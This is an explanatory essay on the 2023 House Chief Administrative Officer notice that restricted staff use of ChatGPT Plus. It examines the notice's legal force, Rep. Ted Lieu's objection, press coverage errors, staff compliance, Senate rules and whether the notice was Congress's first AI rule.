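Szpindor's notice said that offices were "only authorized" to use ChatGPT Plus and were "not authorized" to make it part of their regular workflow. Within days, the CAO's office described the notice in milder terms, telling FedScoop that it was not enforceable by law. A spokesperson said the intent was "to explain best practice guidance consistent with our approved processes and procedures".

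The difference between best practice and a limit on permitted use mattered to anyone deciding whether to comply, because an office can ignore best practice but not the limit.

### Law, House rule, condition or advice

Szpindor's notice was neither a law nor a House rule, because nobody voted on it. A law must pass both chambers and normally needs the president's signature, and House members adopt the chamber's rules by vote at the start of each Congress.

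The notice was more than advice, because the House's cloud policy bars staff from using an outside service for official business without authorization from the Committee on House Administration. Since the committee can refuse a service outright, it can presumably also approve one with conditions. Szpindor wrote that the committee had authorized ChatGPT Plus "provisionally" and subject to "conditions and limitations". An office that used Bard for official business, or ChatGPT Plus for its daily work, was therefore acting without the permission the cloud policy required.

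Part of the notice was advice. Szpindor wrote that staff "must" use the privacy settings, but she only "encouraged" interested offices to read the AI Advisory Group's guidance, so an office could skip it without breaking any condition.

The committee also treated the limits as binding. In its December 2023 update, the Committee on House Administration called the research-and-evaluation limit a "restriction" and wrote that staff "may be allowed" to use ChatGPT Plus in normal work later. This wording implies that staff needed permission, which they would not need if the limit were only a best practice.

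The spokesperson's statement is partly compatible with the notice being binding. Most workplace rules are not enforceable by law, and the "approved processes and procedures" presumably included the committee's authorization. But "best practice" was too weak a description. The notice is best understood as a set of binding conditions on using a technology the House had authorized, though it stated no penalty for breaking them.

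Szpindor had few ways to enforce those conditions. Members hire and fire their own staff, so she could not discipline a legislative assistant who used an unauthorized chatbot. She could have a product blocked on House devices, as she did with Copilot in 2024. That would work against Bard, but it could not limit staff to experimenting with a permitted chatbot rather than using it routinely.

### Lieu's objection

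Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat and one of three members of Congress with a computer science degree, objected publicly that same week. He was an enthusiast for the technology who also wanted to regulate it. In January 2023 he had introduced a nonbinding resolution on regulating AI that ChatGPT had written in full. He told FedScoop that he planned to put a number of questions to the CAO. His argument ran as follows:

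1. Each member decides how the office works. Lieu said workflow was "within the province of each member's office".
2. The CAO had apparently determined that ChatGPT was not a security threat.
3. The CAO therefore had no reason to limit workflow, and every office should use ChatGPT "as they deem fit".

Lieu overstated what the House had decided about security. The committee had approved ChatGPT Plus only for non-sensitive data, and a service that is safe for a published bill may not be safe for a constituent's medical records. Limiting the chatbot's use in routine work also made the data limit easier to follow. A staffer trying it on a few public documents can check each one before pasting it in, but someone using it to answer forty letters a day will probably paste in a constituent's letter eventually.

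He was right that members run their own offices, but one office's mistake can hurt others. House offices share a network and hold one another's confidential material, such as drafts of joint bills, so a staffer who installs a fake chatbot may put more than one member's data at risk. The House Digital Service's guidance, which the Foundation for American Innovation and POPVOX Foundation reproduced, warned that criminals were exploiting the popularity of AI tools to spread malware and collect sensitive data. It told offices to use established tools and be wary of repackaged versions from third parties.

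This is a good reason to limit which products staff use, but a much weaker reason to limit how often they use a product that the House's security staff have reviewed.

Lieu's objection is strongest for a task such as summarizing newly published bills every morning. The text is public, the product is approved, and a wrong summary mostly harms the member who relies on it. The best defense of the workflow limit here is probably that the approval was provisional, and offices that had reorganized their work around ChatGPT would have had to undo the change if the committee had withdrawn it. Szpindor did not give this reason, or any other, for the limit. The House later moved toward Lieu's position with its 2024 AI policy, which allows routine use but still restricts data.

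### What the press got right and wrong

Axios obtained a copy of the notice and reported on it in *Congress sets limits on staff ChatGPT use*, and other outlets followed. The headline named Congress, but the article correctly began with the House. The Hill's *Congress limits ChatGPT use in offices* (2023) had the same mismatch. Engadget's *Congress is reportedly limiting staff use of AI models like ChatGPT* attributed the limits to Congress in both its headline and its opening sentence, then named the House in the next sentence.

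Szpindor had no authority over the Senate, so the notice did not apply to Senate staff. A Senate aide who read only the headlines could have wrongly concluded that Bard was now forbidden.

FedScoop made a more serious mistake when it wrote that offices could not use the chatbot "for any official purposes". FedScoop correctly quoted the ban on using ChatGPT in regular workflow, but the notice doesn't ban all official use. Szpindor authorized offices to test how ChatGPT Plus might be useful to "congressional operations", which is an official purpose.

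Engadget reported that staff could use the chatbot only with publicly accessible data. That matches Szpindor's example about pasted text but is narrower than her general limit, which allowed non-sensitive data. Engadget also suggested that the restrictions would in theory prevent AI-written speeches and legislation. The restrictions would have made it harder to produce these routinely, but an office could still ask ChatGPT Plus for a speech to see how good it was.

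The following spring, GZERO Media's *Congress keeps it old school* correctly stated that the House had banned ChatGPT, "the free version at least", but omitted the limits on the paid version. None of the 2023 reports questioned Szpindor's doubtful claim that Plus had special privacy features.

### Whether staff complied

Lieu's own staff seem not to have changed their habits much, and no sanction is known to have followed. In the week the notice went out, he told a reporter that they regularly used ChatGPT for day-to-day purposes, which the notice did not allow, and that they could also look things up on Bard. He wasn't sure whether they had ChatGPT Plus, but said they would look into getting it if they did not.

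The only estimate of generative AI use across the whole House comes from a guide by the Foundation for American Innovation and POPVOX Foundation. The guide reports that internal scans of House network traffic suggested up to a quarter of staff were regularly using some form of generative AI. It links to a Senate notice from December 2023, so the estimate probably dates from around the end of that year.

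A quarter of about 12,000 staff is 3,000 people, some fifteen times the number in the AI Advisory Group's first phase. That makes widespread disregard of the notice likely but doesn't prove it. The estimate was "up to" a quarter, so 3,000 is a maximum. Some of the use may also have complied with the notice, since offices outside the trial could buy ChatGPT Plus themselves and staff could experiment with it regularly without relying on it. But traffic scans miss anything staff did on their phones away from the House network. The guide gives no details of its method. It adds that uncertainty about the rules was holding adoption back, so some staff may have avoided tools they were allowed to try.

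The 2024 policy did not end the uncertainty. Wilson told House appropriators in March 2026 that staff in every training she had given on Capitol Hill said they felt behind and "unsure of what is permitted". She was asking for $1 million to create an office to train staff, so she had a reason to emphasize the problem.

A Washington Post investigation published in The Philadelphia Inquirer that August found much the same. Its reporters interviewed more than two dozen lawmakers and staffers, and most of the staffers said they didn't know the rules. A former senior Republican aide said "we just had a free-for-all" and wasn't sure whether his team had followed them.

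Under the current rules, a staffer who commits a violation could lose access to AI tools, be suspended or dismissed, or be fined and imprisoned. But nobody the Post asked knew of a case in which either chamber had formally disciplined anyone. The CAO's office said it could not comment on potential enforcement, so some cases may have stayed private. Finding violations depends largely on staffers reporting a colleague or themselves.

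Some offices enforce their own rules. One Republican press secretary found that her assistant was using AI in violation of the office's policy, which was stricter than the House's, and talked to the assistant about it.

When the words "Claude responded" in an amendment summary from Rep. Anna Paulina Luna's office drew attention on social media, she defended the staffer and wrote that it was "not a shocker" because most staff used AI. She also told the Post that many staff used Grok, her favorite chatbot, which was not among the four products the Post listed as cleared for official work in the House. Luna did not say what staff used Grok for, but she spoke openly about an unapproved chatbot, as Lieu had about Bard three years earlier.

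### Was it Congress's first formal rule on generative AI?

There is a good case that the notice was the first of its kind, but not that it was "Congress's first formal generative AI rule".

The notice covered only the House, so calling it Congress's first AI rule is too broad. The Senate's equivalent came from the office of its Sergeant at Arms, the officer responsible for the Senate's security and technology. The Senate Sergeant at Arms' *Conversational AI Services Available for Research and Evaluation* has no date, but Nextgov/FCW's *Senate's top tech official greenlights research use of generative AI* (2023) places it in December 2023. The Senate document's links to risk assessments include what appears to be a timestamp for December 7, so the office probably sent it on or after that day.

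The Senate rated the three chatbots it allowed (ChatGPT, Bard and Bing Chat) a moderate risk if users followed the required controls, and it set the same limits on use and data as the House. Its guidelines improved on Szpindor's in one respect, by warning staff that a series of prompts could reveal information, a risk that her example about pasted text did not cover. The Senate also told staff to assume that others could see whatever they typed, to verify the answers, and to have a person review any content the chatbot produced. Offices could buy ChatGPT Plus only with official funds.

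In March 2026 the Sergeant at Arms' office approved Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT for use with official Senate data, according to FedScoop and the memo published in 404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot*. That September, NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that Senate offices were still not authorized to use more advanced AI tools.

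It is hard to call the notice Congress's first AI rule because the House Digital Service had already given staff advice to accompany the April 2023 licenses. At least in the surviving version, some of that advice was as firm as the notice, such as the instruction that offices "must not" share internal or sensitive documents with AI tools. But the team told offices to check a tool's risks with the House's technology staff before using it. It did not limit staff to one product or announce a decision by the committee.

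The notice may have been the first rule about generative AI, but it was not the first House rule that applied to ChatGPT, because the House's 2016 cloud policy already covered it.

The Post instead gives the title to guidance from 2024. It reports that a private meeting convened by the Committee on House Administration, which about 150 chiefs of staff attended, produced "the first AI guidance for Capitol Hill". The committee held this roundtable on March 19, 2024, and the Committee on House Administration (2024) announced the resulting guardrails on April 17. There are five:

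- People should make the final decisions, especially those with a significant impact.
- AI policies should cover privacy, data security and ethics, and offices should keep accurate inventories of the AI they use.
- Offices should test AI tools before deploying them and keep monitoring them afterward.
- Offices should be open about how they use AI and consider disclosing when it has helped to draft legislation.
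- Members and staff should receive continuing training.

The committee followed its own advice on openness, disclosing in a footnote that it had used an AI tool while drafting the guardrails.

These applied to any AI tool, so they were much broader than the notice, but they came almost ten months later. They also left more to each office, because the committee intended them to be general enough for offices to apply to their own policies and practices. They did gain some force in purchasing, because by June 2024 the committee had written them into its forms for approving technology spending. The Post's description is defensible if "AI guidance" means general principles for all AI, but wrong if it means any guidance, because the April 2023 advice and the notice both came earlier.

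The notice was formal only in a loose sense. Szpindor signed it as an officer of the House, sent it to all staff and cited the committee's authority, but it is not part of the House's numbered series of technology policies. The House's 2024 AI policy is in that series, as House Information Technology Policy 8, and the committee has promised to review it at least once in each annual session. If "formal" means a standing policy of that kind, the 2024 policy was the House's first on AI. The Government Publishing Office, which prints Congress's documents, had already issued a formal AI directive to its own staff on October 25, 2023.

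"Rule" is acceptable if it means a binding condition, but it could easily suggest a rule that the House voted on.

The notice was the first known instruction to all staff of either chamber that set binding conditions on their use of generative AI, and no stronger claim that it was first holds. The word "known" is needed because both chambers keep most of their internal policies private. The Senate had its own AI working group, whose members could get free ChatGPT Plus licenses, and it may have set terms for them before December 2023. The Senate's risk assessment of ChatGPT has a much lower serial number than those of Bard and Bing Chat, which suggests that it reviewed ChatGPT first, but the numbers don't show whether it did so before June.
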